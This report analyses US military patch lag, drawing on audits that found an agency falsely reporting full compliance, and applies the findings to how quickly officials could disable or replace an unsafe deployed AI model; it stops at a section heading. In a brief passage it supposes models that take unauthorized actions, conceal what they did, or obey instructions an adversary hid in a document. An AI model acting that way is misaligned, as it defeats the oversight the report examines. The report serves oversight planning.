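# How quickly US military networks apply patches, and what that suggests about replacing a flawed AI model

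## Military networks, patches and deployed AI models

The United States Department of Defense orders the units that run its computer networks to fix known software flaws by set dates. The usual fix is a patch, a software change issued by the maker. Patch lag is the time that passes before a unit installs it. Auditors have checked for more than 25 years whether units meet their dates, and their findings are relevant to how long the department would need to remove or replace an AI model found to be unsafe after deployment. No public dataset measures patch lag across the department, and officials redact many of the figures that auditors collect, so any estimate has to come from network scans, inspections and a few cases that auditors followed closely.

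Since Executive Order 14347 of September 2025, official papers have also called the Department of Defense the Department of War. The order created secondary titles, and the department's inspector general, for example, keeps its statutory name alongside the new one. This report uses the older name because most of the relevant audits and directives predate the change.

### The networks

The Department of Defense information network is the collection of all the department's networks, classified and unclassified. DoW OIG (2026), the inspector general's office under its new title, put the total in June 2026 at more than 15,000 networks and cloud environments worldwide, with more than 3.2 million endpoints, meaning any devices that connect to a network, from servers to printers.

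These totals are uncertain. The inspector general's summary lists 4 million computers beside the 3.2 million endpoints, although its definition of an endpoint already includes laptops, desktops and servers. Federal News Network's *Cyber Command's order creates 'inflection point' for DoDIN* gives 3.5 million endpoints. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the department's shared computing, asked suppliers for a new patch-tracking system that could hold between 3 and 10 million device records (*Continuous Monitoring and Risk Scoring (CMRS) Request for Information*, 2024). Any claim about the percentage of machines that have a patch depends on the total number of machines, and nobody has published a firm one.

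Two networks carry most of the everyday work relevant here. NIPRNet handles unclassified information, and SIPRNet handles information classified up to Secret. The department deliberately keeps them separate, so a patch delivered to one does not automatically reach the other. Some machines, such as those in stand-alone laboratories, connect to neither. DISA required its tracking system to work on unclassified, classified and disconnected networks, and to accept scan results by manual upload or one-way link. Staff also had to be able to update it by "sneakernet", which means carrying the update over on a disc or drive.

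Ownership of the networks is also divided. Each of the 11 combatant commands, which direct forces in a region or for a function such as transport, has run its own office networks. DISA is to move them onto one shared network, DoDNet, by the end of fiscal 2028. *DISA issues additional notice to industry for massive migration of combatant commands* (Harper, 2026) reported that the move covers about 231,000 users at about 200 sites. When MeriTalk's *Pentagon Seeks to Modernize IT Beyond Network Consolidation* appeared, DoDNet had about a fifth as many users, 34,000 unclassified and about 10,000 at the Secret level, and some 15 other common-use networks had yet to merge. For some years, one order to patch will therefore go to many separately run networks.

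### Who gives the orders

US Cyber Command, which is under the Secretary of Defense, oversees a network defense headquarters that issues and tracks orders about the network. Older papers call this headquarters JFHQ-DODIN, but in May 2025 it became the Department of Defense Cyber Defense Command. Its commander, Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, is also the director of DISA (Mavica, 2025, *JFHQ-DODIN elevated to subordinate unified command; renamed DoD Cyber Defense Command*), so one officer heads both the body that orders patches and the agency that distributes them.

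The headquarters sits above 45 "areas of operation", which broadly match the department's services, combatant commands and agencies. Cyber Command reaffirmed this structure in a September 2024 order. JFHQ-DODIN's *A Unified Force Approach to Managing Risk to the DoDIN* (2025) explains that the order assigns each stretch of network to the commander or director best placed to run and defend it, who must have the authority to direct work there and must answer for the risk. The headquarters, now known by the initials DCDC, can direct all 45 areas and says it also checks whether they have done what it directed.

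DoD OIG's *Audit of the DoD's Actions to Mitigate Ivanti Connect Secure* (2025) describes several kinds of these orders. A cyber tasking order gives the areas information and instructions for protecting the network. A tasking order covers unusual work that the headquarters expects to need only once, and a fragmentary order adds to, changes or cancels tasks in an earlier tasking order. The Information Assurance Vulnerability Management (IAVM) program also issues notices, the most serious of which carry a deadline. Emergency directives from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency bind civilian federal agencies but do not apply to the department's systems.

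The formal chain of command is short and has strong authority. A DoD instruction on vulnerability management (DoD, 2020) gave the head of Cyber Command the power to direct specific fixes and to disconnect systems from the network. But the people who must carry out those orders are spread across many organizations. *DOD Cyberspace Operations* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, counted 434 organizations that conduct cyber operations of any kind, including offensive ones. It also found that command and control is spread across more than two dozen components of the department. GAO had to compile the count itself by writing to 134 organizations, because the department could not readily produce it.

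### One patch, from release to scan

When a software company releases a patch for a widely used operating system, it first enters the department through a central patch repository that DISA maintains. Under the 2020 instruction, DISA tests whether the patch really comes from the vendor and whether anyone has altered it, accidentally or deliberately. DISA then offers the patch on the department's major networks, where automated services can pick it up or an administrator can download it by hand. These tests do not show whether the patch will break a particular radio, ship or hospital system.

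Getting patches from the repository to the machine used to be slow for physical reasons, and in places it may still be. The Army command that maintains software for battlefield communications once mailed updates to units on CDs. *CECOM launches software repository for faster, easier cyber patching* (Kriss, 2020) describes how the command later moved to electronic delivery and merged more than 10 download sites into one, covering over 70 systems on both NIPRNet and SIPRNet. Some systems still could not receive patches that way, for reasons that included limited bandwidth. According to the software company Red Hat, administrators traditionally downloaded SIPRNet updates on an unclassified machine, burned them to disc and carried them across. Red Hat, whose software is part of the newer DISA system that replaces this practice, says patches now deploy 78% faster, but it gives no baseline and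 is describing its own product.

Meanwhile, the notice or order travels down the chain, and each unit has to work out whether it owns the affected software, which can be difficult. In the 2024 case involving Ivanti remote-access devices, one organization received official notice of the orders late, and its inventory listed the devices under another maker's name, Juniper. A senior Pentagon technology official quoted by MeriTalk complained of having to make decisions from "three-month-old Excel sheets".

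The next step is testing the patch on the unit's own setup. Delay is easiest to justify here, because a patch changes a working system that people under fire may depend on. Lawrence (2026), in *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in 'potential peril'*, reported that Stanton gave the example of an infantryman in contact with the enemy whose radio depends on the network. Stanton was talking about configuration changes by AI agents that nobody understands, and he called the risk of cutting that soldier's communications unacceptable. The same worry applies to an untested patch. Yet in the same speech he said that the military had "postponed and deferred" maintenance for three decades and could no longer put off patching. Both points seem right, and they conflict in every decision about when to install a patch.

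The 2020 instruction leaves it to the components (the services, commands and agencies) to then approve and schedule the change. They write their own schedules and fix the most severe flaws first. A public scoring system rates severity from 0 to 10, with 9.0 and above counted as critical. The rules therefore allow a flaw with a low score to go unpatched for a long time. Stanton argued that this ordering no longer works well, because attackers can now use AI to chain together flaws that look insignificant individually.

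Installing a patch may mean taking a system out of service, and a unit at sea or in the field may have no good time to do that. A unit that cannot install the patch in time can file a plan of action and milestones, an approved document that lists the flaw, the interim protections and a date for the fix. These protections are called mitigation because they reduce the harm the flaw could do, while remediation removes the flaw itself. Summary statistics can easily hide this difference, because a filed plan can satisfy an alert while the old software keeps running.

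The last step is a vulnerability scan, an automated check of the machines on a network for known flaws and missing patches. The inspector general treats it as the objective test of whether a patch was installed. The 2020 instruction requires monthly scans of systems that had the flaw, and DISA's tracking system uses results from several scanning tools to calculate compliance with IAVM notices. If a unit patches a machine the day after a scan, the records may show the flaw for another month. A worse error occurs when the scanner never reaches a machine, because the records then leave out its missing patches entirely.

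It is hard to tell from public documents where units lose the most time. The inspector general's 2026 summary traces backlogs to missed testing, deferred approvals and uneven deployment, but gives no number of days for any of them.

### Three ways to count patch lag

The 2020 instruction requires components to compute their "mean time to patch" but does not define when that time begins. The choice of starting point can change the result a great deal.

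In an invented example, a vendor releases a patch on March 1. The department orders units on March 8 to install it by March 29, and one unit installs it on April 12. The patch lag is 42 days counted from the vendor's release, 35 from the order and 14 from the deadline. All three figures are correct. The first measures how long an attacker had to study the patch and use the flaw against the unit. The second comes closer to measuring how fast the chain of command works. The third measures only lateness, so a unit that installed the patch on March 28 would have no lag by that measure, even though its machine stayed vulnerable for 27 days after the patch came out.

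Sometimes the order comes before the patch. The headquarters issued its first order on the Ivanti flaws on January 9, 2024, and Ivanti released its first patch on January 31. Measuring patching time from that order would include 22 days in which no unit could have installed a patch. What the order told units to do in the meantime is redacted.

Mean time to patch normally counts only installed patches, because the others have no end date yet. If a unit patches nine machines in ten days each and the tenth is still unpatched after a year, its mean is ten days. For a dangerous flaw, the tenth machine may matter most, so the share of machines still unpatched on a given date is often more informative than the mean.

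### Deployed AI models

An AI model such as a large language model is essentially a file of numbers called weights, often many gigabytes in size. Training sets the weights, which determine how the model responds to any input. A server loads the weights and answers requests from applications, such as a chat window or a tool that searches documents. One server can supply many applications, and copies of the same weights can be on many servers, for example one on NIPRNet and another on SIPRNet. If the model runs in its developer's own data center, the department may never hold the file.

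Some applications take actions as well as answer questions. An AI agent, for example, is a model connected to software tools so that it can carry out a task in several steps. The Army already uses agents on its part of the network. According to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), the Army's cyber commander said in October 2026 that people still check all of the agents' work, while the command decides week by week what to let them do alone.

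A flawed model here means one that turns out after deployment to behave unsafely, for example by taking unauthorized actions, concealing what it has done, or obeying instructions that an adversary has hidden in a document. An ordinary patch can remove a bug in the server program, but unsafe behavior usually arises from the weights as a whole, and engineers can seldom identify and correct the weights responsible. They can restrict what the model is allowed to do, which is mitigation, or retrain it, which produces a new set of weights that also needs testing.

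Network operators can disable a flawed model or replace it. Disabling it stops its use, which could take minutes where one server supplies every application. Replacing it also restores the work it did, using another model, but every application built around the old model then needs checking against the new one's behavior. If an agent has been managing part of a network, even switching it off changes a working system that infantry may depend on.

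## Deadlines under the Information Assurance Vulnerability Management program

A deadline shows what the officials who set it thought units could manage, or at least what they were willing to demand, but not how fast units worked. Officials may pick a date they expect some units to miss because a tight date gets the others moving. The exceptions they allow are often better evidence of what they thought feasible. The main exception under the IAVM program was broad, since a unit that could not patch in time could file a plan instead.

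### Origins and management

In 1997 a military exercise, Eligible Receiver, showed that hostile forces could penetrate the department's networks, and in early 1998 a series of real attacks strengthened the case for putting one body in charge of defending them. DISA began sending vulnerability alerts the same year. By March 2001 it had issued 27 alerts on potentially severe flaws and about 46 bulletins and advisories on lesser ones, according to GAO's *Information Security* (2001). That averages at most one alert a month, for a department that then relied on more than 2.5 million unclassified computers.

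According to GAO, the Department of Defense reported that organizations could have prevented more than 94 percent of its 118 confirmed intrusions in 1999 by following existing alerts and guidance. The share is probably lower for all intrusions, because those that exploit unknown flaws are harder to detect. A deadline for applying fixes also doesn't prevent units from accidentally undoing them later when they modify or upgrade a system, which officials said may have happened in some units.

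The Deputy Secretary of Defense backed the alerts in a memorandum of December 30, 1999. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit Report on Information Assurance Challenges* (2000), he wrote that information assurance, the protection of information and the systems that hold it, could no longer be a secondary concern.

Responsibility for the program then moved several times. By 2008, Joint Task Force-Global Network Operations was issuing the notices. Cyber Command, then subordinate to US Strategic Command, took over in June 2010. It now runs the program through its network defense headquarters.

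*Improvements Are Needed to the Defense Finance and Accounting Service Information Assurance* (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2012), an audit of the agency that handles the department's payments and accounts, found that the program's two governing documents dated from January and March 2001. Nobody had reissued or cancelled them since, although the department's own policy required a review within five years. In June 2009 the Joint Staff cancelled the manual that contained the program's procedures, and officials were still working on a replacement when the audit appeared nearly three years later. The manual that now covers the program, CJCSM 6510.02, is restricted, so outsiders have to work out the deadlines from older public rules and the few alerts that auditors have described.

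### What each notice required

The U.S. Marine Corps' 2008 service-wide bulletin, *USMC Information Assurance Vulnerability Management (IAVM) Program*, defined the notices then in use.

| Notice | Threat to the department | Acknowledge receipt | Make the fix | Report compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert (IAVA) | Immediate and significant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bulletin (IAVB) | Not immediate, but could grow | Yes | Yes | No |
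| Technical advisory | Low | No | For information only | No |

Units had to act on both alerts and bulletins, but they reported results to the joint headquarters only for alerts. Compliance figures based on those reports therefore cover the most serious notices but omit bulletins, even those that affected many machines. The rules on bulletins had become stricter. According to GAO, the services in 2001 followed the recommendations in bulletins and advisories as they thought necessary. In 2011 the Joint Chiefs of Staff confirmed that units had to comply with bulletins, and it discontinued technical advisories.

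A separate scale graded the flaw itself. A Category I flaw gave an unauthorized user immediate access to a system, while a Category II flaw could lead to unauthorized access. An alert could concern either. The finance agency's auditors sampled 59 alerts from January 2009 to June 2011, and 20 of them were for Category II flaws. The 2020 instruction uses the 0-to-10 scores instead, so severity labels from before and after the change do not match.

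Cyber Command staff told the auditors that they reviewed flaws reported by Symantec, a security software company, and by open sources, and issued alerts for those that posed an immediate and severe threat. The services and the people who ran each system were responsible for the rest. The U.S. Marine Corps told its administrators that the notices identified only the most critical patches and that they should apply all the others without waiting for an order.

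Each command also had to decide which machines to patch first. An older department security control, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *VIVM-1 Vulnerability Management*, included a check that the command had designated its critical servers, other servers and workstations in writing for this purpose. The alert's deadline applied to all of them, but a command short of staff would presumably patch the workstations last.

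### Patch or file a plan

The central rule was that by the deadline a unit must either have patched every affected machine or have an approved plan of action and milestones for the rest. In one bulletin, the U.S. Marine Corps insisted that the program allowed no extensions and directed commands that could not meet the date because of operations to use the plan process. But in the same bulletin it asked its own vulnerability team to report "compliance and extensions" to the joint headquarters, so the distinction between a plan and an extension may not have meant much to the people using it.

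To get a plan approved, a Marine unit had to identify each machine by name and network address and attach a complete scan of it no more than 14 days old. The unit also had to explain how it would protect the machines until it patched them, and officials were to reject any request that left this out. A single official could approve plans for the whole Marine Corps network, and the joint task force had the final review. A combatant commander could still overrule the approval and hold the unit to the original date. These conditions suggest that the people running the program wanted patching to be easier than asking for more time.

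Once approved, however, a plan could last a long time. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Information Assurance (IA) and Support to Computer Network Defense (CND)* (2011), the instruction then in force across the department, required units to keep an approved plan in place until the system complied or left the network. Plans needed completion dates, but the instruction did not limit how far off they could be. If a program had no money for the fix, its manager could tie the milestones to when funds would arrive, which could easily mean waiting for the next budget.

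The Joint Chiefs of Staff had units report each affected system at one of three levels: compliant, not compliant, or not compliant but with an approved plan. But in 2012 the DoD Office of Inspector General counted preparing a plan as remediation, while the 2020 instruction uses the word only for removing the flaw. An older figure for "remediated" flaws may therefore include machines that still ran the vulnerable software.

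Cyber Command's own staff considered a patch better than a plan. They told the auditors that patching was the first line of defense. They said firewalls and intrusion detection could reduce the damage, but a network that relied on those controls was at greater risk than one whose machines had the patch.

The 55 alerts that the auditors reviewed set a deadline for patching or planning, but no time limit for vulnerable machines found afterward, such as a laptop that was in a cupboard on the day of the deadline. Cyber Command staff said that units should patch or plan for such machines immediately, but they did not add a time limit to the alerts until December 2011.

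A Marine unit had to keep every system affected by an alert compliant until the unit retired the system or upgraded to one without the flaw, or until the joint task force withdrew the alert. This requirement at least covered fixes that units undid by accident.

### Alert 2011-A-0078

Cyber Command issued alert 2011-A-0078 on June 16, 2011, about a flaw that could allow an attacker to mount a denial-of-service attack, which makes a system unavailable to its users. Components had until July 7 to patch the vulnerable systems or have a plan with tasks and completion dates. That gave them 21 days, or 14 working days.

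Organizations could not spend all of that time patching. Under the 2011 instruction, the alert first went to a contact in each service, command and agency, who read the technical details on Cyber Command's website and judged the effect on the organization. The contact acknowledged receipt and passed the alert down to program managers and system administrators. The administrators then found the affected machines and either fixed them or wrote a plan. Their reports went back up the same chain, and the contact combined them for Cyber Command. Some components had a head start because Cyber Command sent drafts of its alerts to selected organizations for technical comment before publishing them.

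Waiting for permission could take up much of the remaining time. The U.S. Marine Corps distinguished locally controlled systems from those controlled by a central program office, such as the Global Command and Control System. For a centrally controlled system, the unit running the machines could not apply the fix until the program office approved it. If one machine hosted several such systems, every program office involved had to approve. Until they did, the unit had to report the machines as unpatched but was not responsible for them. Each order set a date by which program offices had to answer. Where another service owned the system, the Marines could only press for an answer and report that none had come.

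The Marine Corps had a good reason for this: a patch that suits one program on a machine may break another, and it wanted to protect both function and security. But this meant that the unit that missed a deadline had not always caused the delay. Changing an AI model on a shared server could run into the same problem if several program offices own applications that depend on the model and each has to agree first.

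In 2011, department officials apparently thought three weeks was enough for every component to receive an alert, find the affected machines and take formal action on each one. They cannot have expected every machine to be patched by then, or they would not have needed the plan. For patching itself, 21 days seems to be the time they expected an ordinary unit to need for an ordinary system, when no outside approval was pending and the patch caused no trouble.

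This one alert's date should not stand for the whole program, because deadlines varied from alert to alert. Officials may well have allowed less time for flaws that gave an attacker control of a machine. The 2012 audit also does not say when the vendor released the patch, so the patch lag counted from release is unknown. The 2024 emergency orders on Ivanti devices allow a closer look at the time between release, order and installation.

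### Blocking and disconnecting systems

Under the 2011 instruction, a unit that could neither carry out an order nor mitigate the flaw had to block the system or disconnect it from the network. If the official responsible for a system could not submit the required plan, they had to order the affected machines off the network. The U.S. Marine Corps warned that it could withdraw a non-compliant system's authority to operate, which might mean physically removing the system at once.

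Strategic Command could also order a system disconnected if it judged that losing the system was less risky than leaving the wider network exposed. This test is reasonable but relies heavily on judgment, and the systems that are hardest to patch may also be the ones a commander least wants to lose. The 2020 instruction omits this test and lets Cyber Command's commander order a disconnection in response to threat activity as well as software flaws.

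The Joint Chiefs of Staff also described a milder penalty, a compliance watch list for components that reported late, left machines unpatched or lacked an approved plan. A component could also be put on the list if an attacker exploited a flaw it had reported as fixed. Individuals who knowingly or negligently put systems at risk faced penalties ranging from a warning to dismissal, and military personnel could be punished under military law.

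All of these measures, including the power to disconnect, depended on somebody knowing that a machine was vulnerable. Auditors at the finance agency found that staff had reported full compliance with alerts when some machines remained unpatched. Cyber Command could not easily identify machines for follow-up if its records listed them as fixed.

This power is also the closest thing in the patching rules to an order to disable an AI model. The 2020 instruction applies to flaws in all software on the department's network. It also lets Cyber Command act against threat activity, so officials could probably disconnect a server running a misbehaving model without first agreeing that the behavior counts as a software vulnerability. Officials would have less control over a model that the developer runs in its own data center. For leased systems, the DoD instruction relies on contract language to enforce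 the duty to mitigate flaws. Cyber Command could presumably still cut the department's connection to such a model, but the contract would determine what the developer had to do next and how soon.

### No day count in the 2020 instruction

DoDI 8531.01, which has governed vulnerability management since September 2020, does not set a number of days for installing a patch, and its glossary has no entry for the IAVM program. Components must track their mean time to patch, the success rate of their patch deployments, and their average exposure to vulnerabilities. They decide case by case whether to remove a flaw or mitigate it, and must weigh factors including the value of the system, how often they expect losses, and the cost.

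The instruction also directs components to designate who can accept risk. Accepting a risk means deciding to tolerate it, which gives a component an option besides patching a machine or planning to patch it. Components must report the status of both mitigations and accepted risks to the network defense headquarters.

Deadlines remain, and the day counts are in the notices themselves, cyber orders, the restricted manual and local rules. One missile-defense site required its staff to fix critical flaws within 7 days and high-severity ones within 30. Those figures are not directly comparable with the 21 days in alert 2011-A-0078, because the site ranked flaws by severity score, whereas Cyber Command issued an alert when it judged the threat to the whole department to be immediate.

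The public instruction sets no maximum patch lag, so a component meets the requirement to calculate a mean whether the result is 20 days or 90. Officials may have left out a number because no single number suits office computers, hospital equipment and ships at sea. They may also have wanted to keep the day counts where they could change them quickly and adversaries could not look them up.

### Civilian deadlines

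The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes its patching deadlines, which bind only civilian federal agencies but show what officials with a comparable problem thought reasonable. Its Binding Operational Directive 19-02, issued in April 2019, gave agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws and 30 days to fix high-severity ones in systems that anyone can reach from the internet.

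Two years later, Binding Operational Directive 22-01 set up a public catalog of flaws that attackers were known to be using. As issued in November 2021, it allowed two weeks by default to fix flaws with an identification number from 2021 or later, and six months for older ones. CISA could shorten either period if the risk was grave.

The deadline in the 2011 military alert falls between CISA's 15-day and 30-day limits, and the missile-defense site's limit for critical flaws was about half of CISA's. But the deadlines are counted from different dates. CISA's 2019 limits run from the day its scans first detect a flaw on an agency's system, while a military alert's deadline runs from the day the alert is issued. If a scan first found a critical flaw on a server 30 days after the flaw was announced, a civilian agency would have another 15 days to fix it, while a military unit under a 21-day alert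 issued on the day of the announcement would already be nine days late.

A plan also has a different effect in the civilian system. Under the 2019 directive, an agency that missed the deadline received a list of its overdue flaws from CISA and had three working days to return it with its reasons, its interim protections and an expected completion date. The agency still counted as late, whereas a military unit with an approved plan would have counted as on time with its machines in the same condition. Comparing military and civilian compliance rates would therefore mislead unless the comparison counted machines on plans separately.

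## Reported compliance checked against network scans

In 2011 each service, command and agency entered its own compliance figures in the Vulnerability Management System, a database Cyber Command used to track its alerts. The department could already test those figures with vulnerability scans. A few years earlier the U.S. Marine Corps had told its vulnerability team to scan every asset on the Marine network to validate compliance, and DISA made its own validation visits. The results of such checks rarely become public.

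The most detailed public test of reported compliance is the 2012 audit of the Defense Finance and Accounting Service, in which the DoD Office of Inspector General compared what the agency had told Cyber Command with what a scanner found on its network. The auditors had some reason to expect a gap, because in March 2011 the head of Cyber Command told a House committee that unapplied patches and similar neglect "cause us more trouble than I like to admit".

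### How the auditors tested the reports

The auditors chose the finance agency because it had many machines, about 15,000, and was reporting 100 percent compliance with most of its alerts. That was a sensible way to choose a network for testing reports, but it makes the agency unrepresentative of the whole department. A component that reported having unpatched machines might have had a smaller gap between its reports and the actual state of its network.

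Between January 2009 and June 2011, the joint task force and then Cyber Command issued 107 alerts about flaws in the two most serious categories. The auditors selected all 39 alerts for Category I flaws, the more serious kind, and a random 20 of the 68 for Category II flaws. The set of Category II alerts changed during the audit, so the inspector general's statisticians did not project the results from those 20 to all 68.

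Agency staff ran the scans in Indianapolis using Retina, the scanner the department then recommended, and the auditors watched them configure it. The first scan was in the week of August 15, 2011, and the second was about ten weeks later, in the week of October 24. The August scan looked for flaws described in 55 of the 59 sampled alerts, because Cyber Command had superseded three and the auditors left one out by mistake. By October Cyber Command had superseded five more, so the second scan covered 50.

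The agency had reported every affected machine as compliant with these alerts. The alerts' deadlines all fell before July 15, 2011, so they had all passed a month before the August scan. If the agency's reports had been right and nothing on the network had changed since, neither scan would have found a noncompliant machine.

### What the scans found

| | August 2011 | October 2011 |
|---|---|---|
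| Alerts covered by the scan | 55 | 50 |
| Alerts with at least one open flaw | 32 | 31 |
| Machines with at least one open flaw | 430 | 594 |
| Open flaws | 1,007 | 1,189 |

Of the 1,007 flaws that the scanner found in August, 507 were still open on 199 machines ten weeks later, in October. Cyber Command expected units to patch immediately or put the machines on a plan of action and milestones, but the agency had not put any of these machines on a plan. Agency staff had run the August scan, so they presumably had the list of affected machines from then on.

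In February 2012, as the audit was ending, the agency said that 19 of the 507 reported flaws, on 12 of the 199 machines, were false positives. The auditors did not check this claim. If it is right, 488 flaws remained on 187 machines, which is still about half.

About 3 percent of the machines on the network had open flaws in August, and about 4 percent did in October. Unless the sampled alerts applied to only a small part of the network, the agency must have patched most of the machines it was supposed to. Its patching was much better than its reporting, but an attacker would look for the machines it missed.

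### Open flaws and the speed of fixing them

The number of open flaws rose by 18 percent between the August and October scans, even though half of the August flaws had gone. Up to 500 flaws closed, but the October scan found 682 that the August scan had not. The increase did not come from new alerts, because the October scan covered only a subset of the August alerts. The auditors did not trace where the 682 came from. Some were probably on laptops that had been off the network in August. Others may have been on new machines, or on machines that staff had rebuilt from an old, unpatched copy of the software. The agency said the number of machines on its network could change many times a day.

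A count of open flaws is therefore a poor measure of how fast staff fix them. The count can grow at an agency that patches quickly if vulnerable machines keep arriving, and it can be small at a slow one if the network rarely changes. A single scan measures only the count. Comparing two scans shows how many of the same flaws closed in between, which gives some idea of speed, although estimating a patch lag from the finance agency's figures has several problems.

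The agency can have fixed at most 500 flaws. The October scan no longer looked for flaws from five alerts that Cyber Command had superseded since August, so any August flaws from those alerts would have dropped out of the comparison whether or not anyone had patched them. Staff may also have retired some of the machines or switched them off that week.

A more serious problem is that the August scan could only find flaws that had already outlasted their deadlines. In a hypothetical case, an alert affects 1,000 machines and staff patch 980 of them within the three weeks allowed. A scan a month after the deadline finds the other 20, and ten weeks later half of those are still unpatched, even though the agency patched 98 percent of its machines on time. The finance agency's 507 out of 1,007 is likewise a share of the flaws that had already missed their deadlines.

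The auditors also did not publish a breakdown of the flaws by age or say when vendors had released the patches. In October, each of the 507 flaws was more than 100 days past its alert's deadline. The oldest alerts in the sample dated from January 2009, so some flaws could have been open for more than two years. The scans show that a flaw still open at this agency a month after its deadline had roughly an even chance of being open ten weeks later. They don't show how long the agency took to patch an ordinary machine, and a mean time to patch can't be calculated from them.

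### The agency's own records

The auditors also checked 51 alerts that the agency had reported as fully met between September 2010 and August 2011 against the internal compliance reports that staff had used to make those entries. For 42 of the 51, the internal reports listed machines that were not compliant. The error rate was 82 percent both for the 17 alerts from the audit's main sample, where 14 entries were wrong, and for the other 34, where 28 were wrong.

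In 42 cases, staff had a document showing unpatched machines but told Cyber Command there were none. For one alert from February 2011, the internal report showed 245 unpatched machines. This is in some ways a worse finding than the scan results, because an honest report can disagree with a later scan when machines join or leave the network.

The 82 percent is a share of alerts, so an alert with one unpatched machine counts the same as the one with 245. The scans show that the agency had patched most of its machines, though the figure could easily be read to mean the opposite. If a headquarters asks each component only whether it has met an alert, it will get a wrong answer from an agency that has patched all but a few machines and answers yes.

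### Why the reports were wrong

The agency's written procedure required staff to change the compliance figure in the database to 100 percent once 99 percent of affected machines were compliant. On a network of 15,000 machines, this allowed up to 150 to stay unpatched without appearing in the report. Staff also did not prepare a plan for these machines.

Cyber Command staff called the threshold inappropriate because it hid the true risk. Agency staff said the risk was minimal because they had firewalls, intrusion detection and security software on every machine. This argument has some merit, since the last few machines are often the hardest to patch and may not be worth much effort. But the program handled such machines through approved plans. By reporting 100 percent, staff decided on their own to leave machines unpatched, and neither the approving official nor Cyber Command knew there was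 a decision to make.

The threshold does not explain everything. The February 2011 alert had 245 unpatched machines, which is more than 1 percent of 15,000, so it should have failed the agency's own test unless the network was much larger in February than in August.

The agency also could not support the number of affected machines it had reported for 28 of 52 sampled alerts. Staff had entered the same number for 16 alerts between May 2010 and June 2011, and another number for 12 alerts between May 2009 and October 2010 (both numbers are redacted). The numbers came from occasional queries that counted all the machines on the network, and staff reused these totals for months as the number affected by each alert.

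An alert about a program that runs only on servers would affect far fewer machines than the whole network contains. The auditors do not say whether staff also applied the 99 percent test to the whole network, but if they did, the test would have been very lenient. If an alert affected 2,000 machines, 150 unpatched ones would be 7.5 percent of those affected but only 1 percent of the network.

An order to remove an AI model would depend on the same kind of count, because headquarters would have to know how many servers held the weights. Far fewer servers would hold them than there are office computers, so an accurate list should be easier to make. But a 99 percent rule would be more dangerous for AI models, because a single remaining copy can serve many applications.

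By reporting full compliance, the agency also avoided having to write plans. When it did report machines on plans, for 18 of the 52 alerts, it could produce only 11 of the plans, and the chief information officer had approved none of those on time. He approved one 25 days late. Four of the seven missing plans dated from 2009, when the agency had no central file for them. For two others, staff said they had installed the patches but reported it a day late, so they never wrote a plan. The agency did not provide the seventh.

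Anyone filling in the database could thus choose between an entry that created paperwork and a deadline for a senior official, and one that created neither. The auditors did not accuse anyone of deception, and staff who followed the written procedure may well have thought they were doing as they were told. According to the agency's deputy director for strategy and support, a subordinate had introduced the threshold without the chief information officer's knowledge and had no authority to do so. The DoD Office of Inspector General accepted this reply. The threshold stayed in the agency's procedure until December 2011, four months after the auditors' first visit, when the agency began requiring 100 percent.

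The auditors also blamed the department's outdated guidance and cancelled procedures manual, but this seems a weaker explanation for the false reports. Staff could read in the alerts that compliance was mandatory, so they did not need a newer manual to know that 99 percent was not enough. The guidance probably mattered more for the 507 flaws that stayed open between the scans, because the alerts did not yet set a time limit for machines that a unit found late.

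### What one office network can show

In one case, a component reported full compliance for months while its own records showed otherwise, and Cyber Command did not notice. One case cannot show how often this happened elsewhere.

The agency's network was also unusually simple to patch. It consisted of workstations and servers for accounting work, with no weapons or ships attached, and nobody used it under fire. Units with harder networks may have been slower, or they may have been more careful because a flaw that mattered little to an accounting office could matter a great deal to them. The audit doesn't show which guess is right. It also doesn't measure the harm the flaws did, since the auditors knew of no intruder who had used them.

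The results are 15 years old. The agency dropped its threshold, and the department's current tracking system calculates compliance from scan results, so it should be harder to inflate the number by hand. But the figures still leave out machines that the scanner misses, so a current compliance rate could be too high even if nobody has altered it. The DoW OIG (2026) wrote that risks from vulnerability and patch management continue to affect the department's ability to protect its networks. This suggests that the subject still matters, but it doesn't justify applying the 2011 percentages to networks today.

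### Other audits of the alert program

Auditors had looked into compliance before they examined the finance agency. The DoD OIG issued *DoD Compliance With the Information Assurance Vulnerability Alert Policy* on December 1, 2000, eleven months after the Deputy Secretary of Defense told components to follow the alerts. The inspector general's public list gives the report's title and date but not its findings. Compliance was still a concern in March 2001, when GAO listed getting individual units to comply with alerts among the challenges the department faced in responding to computer attacks.

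An audit of the whole program, *Improvements Are Needed to the DoD Information Assurance Vulnerability Management Program*, followed on August 12, 2011, three days before the first scan in Indianapolis. The DoD OIG marked it For Official Use Only, but the finance agency audit describes several of its recommendations. The inspector general asked the department to update its two policy documents from 2001, the Joint Staff to replace the cancelled manual, and Cyber Command to add to its alerts a time limit for machines found after the deadline.

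Cyber Command added the time limit within about four months. The other two took longer. The department and the Joint Staff agreed to make the changes but were still working on them in April 2012. The program audit was still on a list of reports with unresolved recommendations in August 2013, two years after it was done. The DoD OIG (2013) compiled the list from auditors' follow-up records and warned that it might be incomplete. The list does not identify which of the audit's recommendations remained open. Still, it fits the rest of the record that one headquarters could change the wording of its own alerts in a few months, while a policy that several offices had to agree on took years.

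In July 2013 the inspector general published an audit of DISA itself. According to MuckRock's *Report finds Pentagon plagued by sweeping cybersecurity vulnerabilities*, more than 10 percent of the flaws reported at DISA in August 2012 were still unaddressed two months later. The auditors blamed inconsistent and inadequate procedures for reporting flaws and patches. They again found no breach and guidance that nobody had updated since 2001.

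DISA's 10 percent and the finance agency's 50 percent may not be comparable, even though the intervals are similar, because the two starting lists may differ a good deal. The finance agency's list contained only flaws that were at least a month past their deadlines. If DISA's list included newly announced flaws, many of them would have been easy to fix, which could explain why a smaller share remained after two months. DISA may also have been faster, given its expertise and its control of the patch repository. A fair comparison would need the number of flaws and their ages, which MuckRock did not give.

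Evidence of this kind can take a long time to become public. Musgrave's request for the DISA audit, *DISA Needs to Improve Its Information Assurance Vulnerability Management Program* (2013), went to the inspector general within a week of the audit being issued. Officials replied month after month that agencies outside the inspector general's office were reviewing the text. The review lasted nearly two years, and officials then released the audit without redactions. The finance agency had asked the inspector general to withhold its own audit, arguing that publication might encourage attacks on its network.

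## Scans of classified networks by the inspector general

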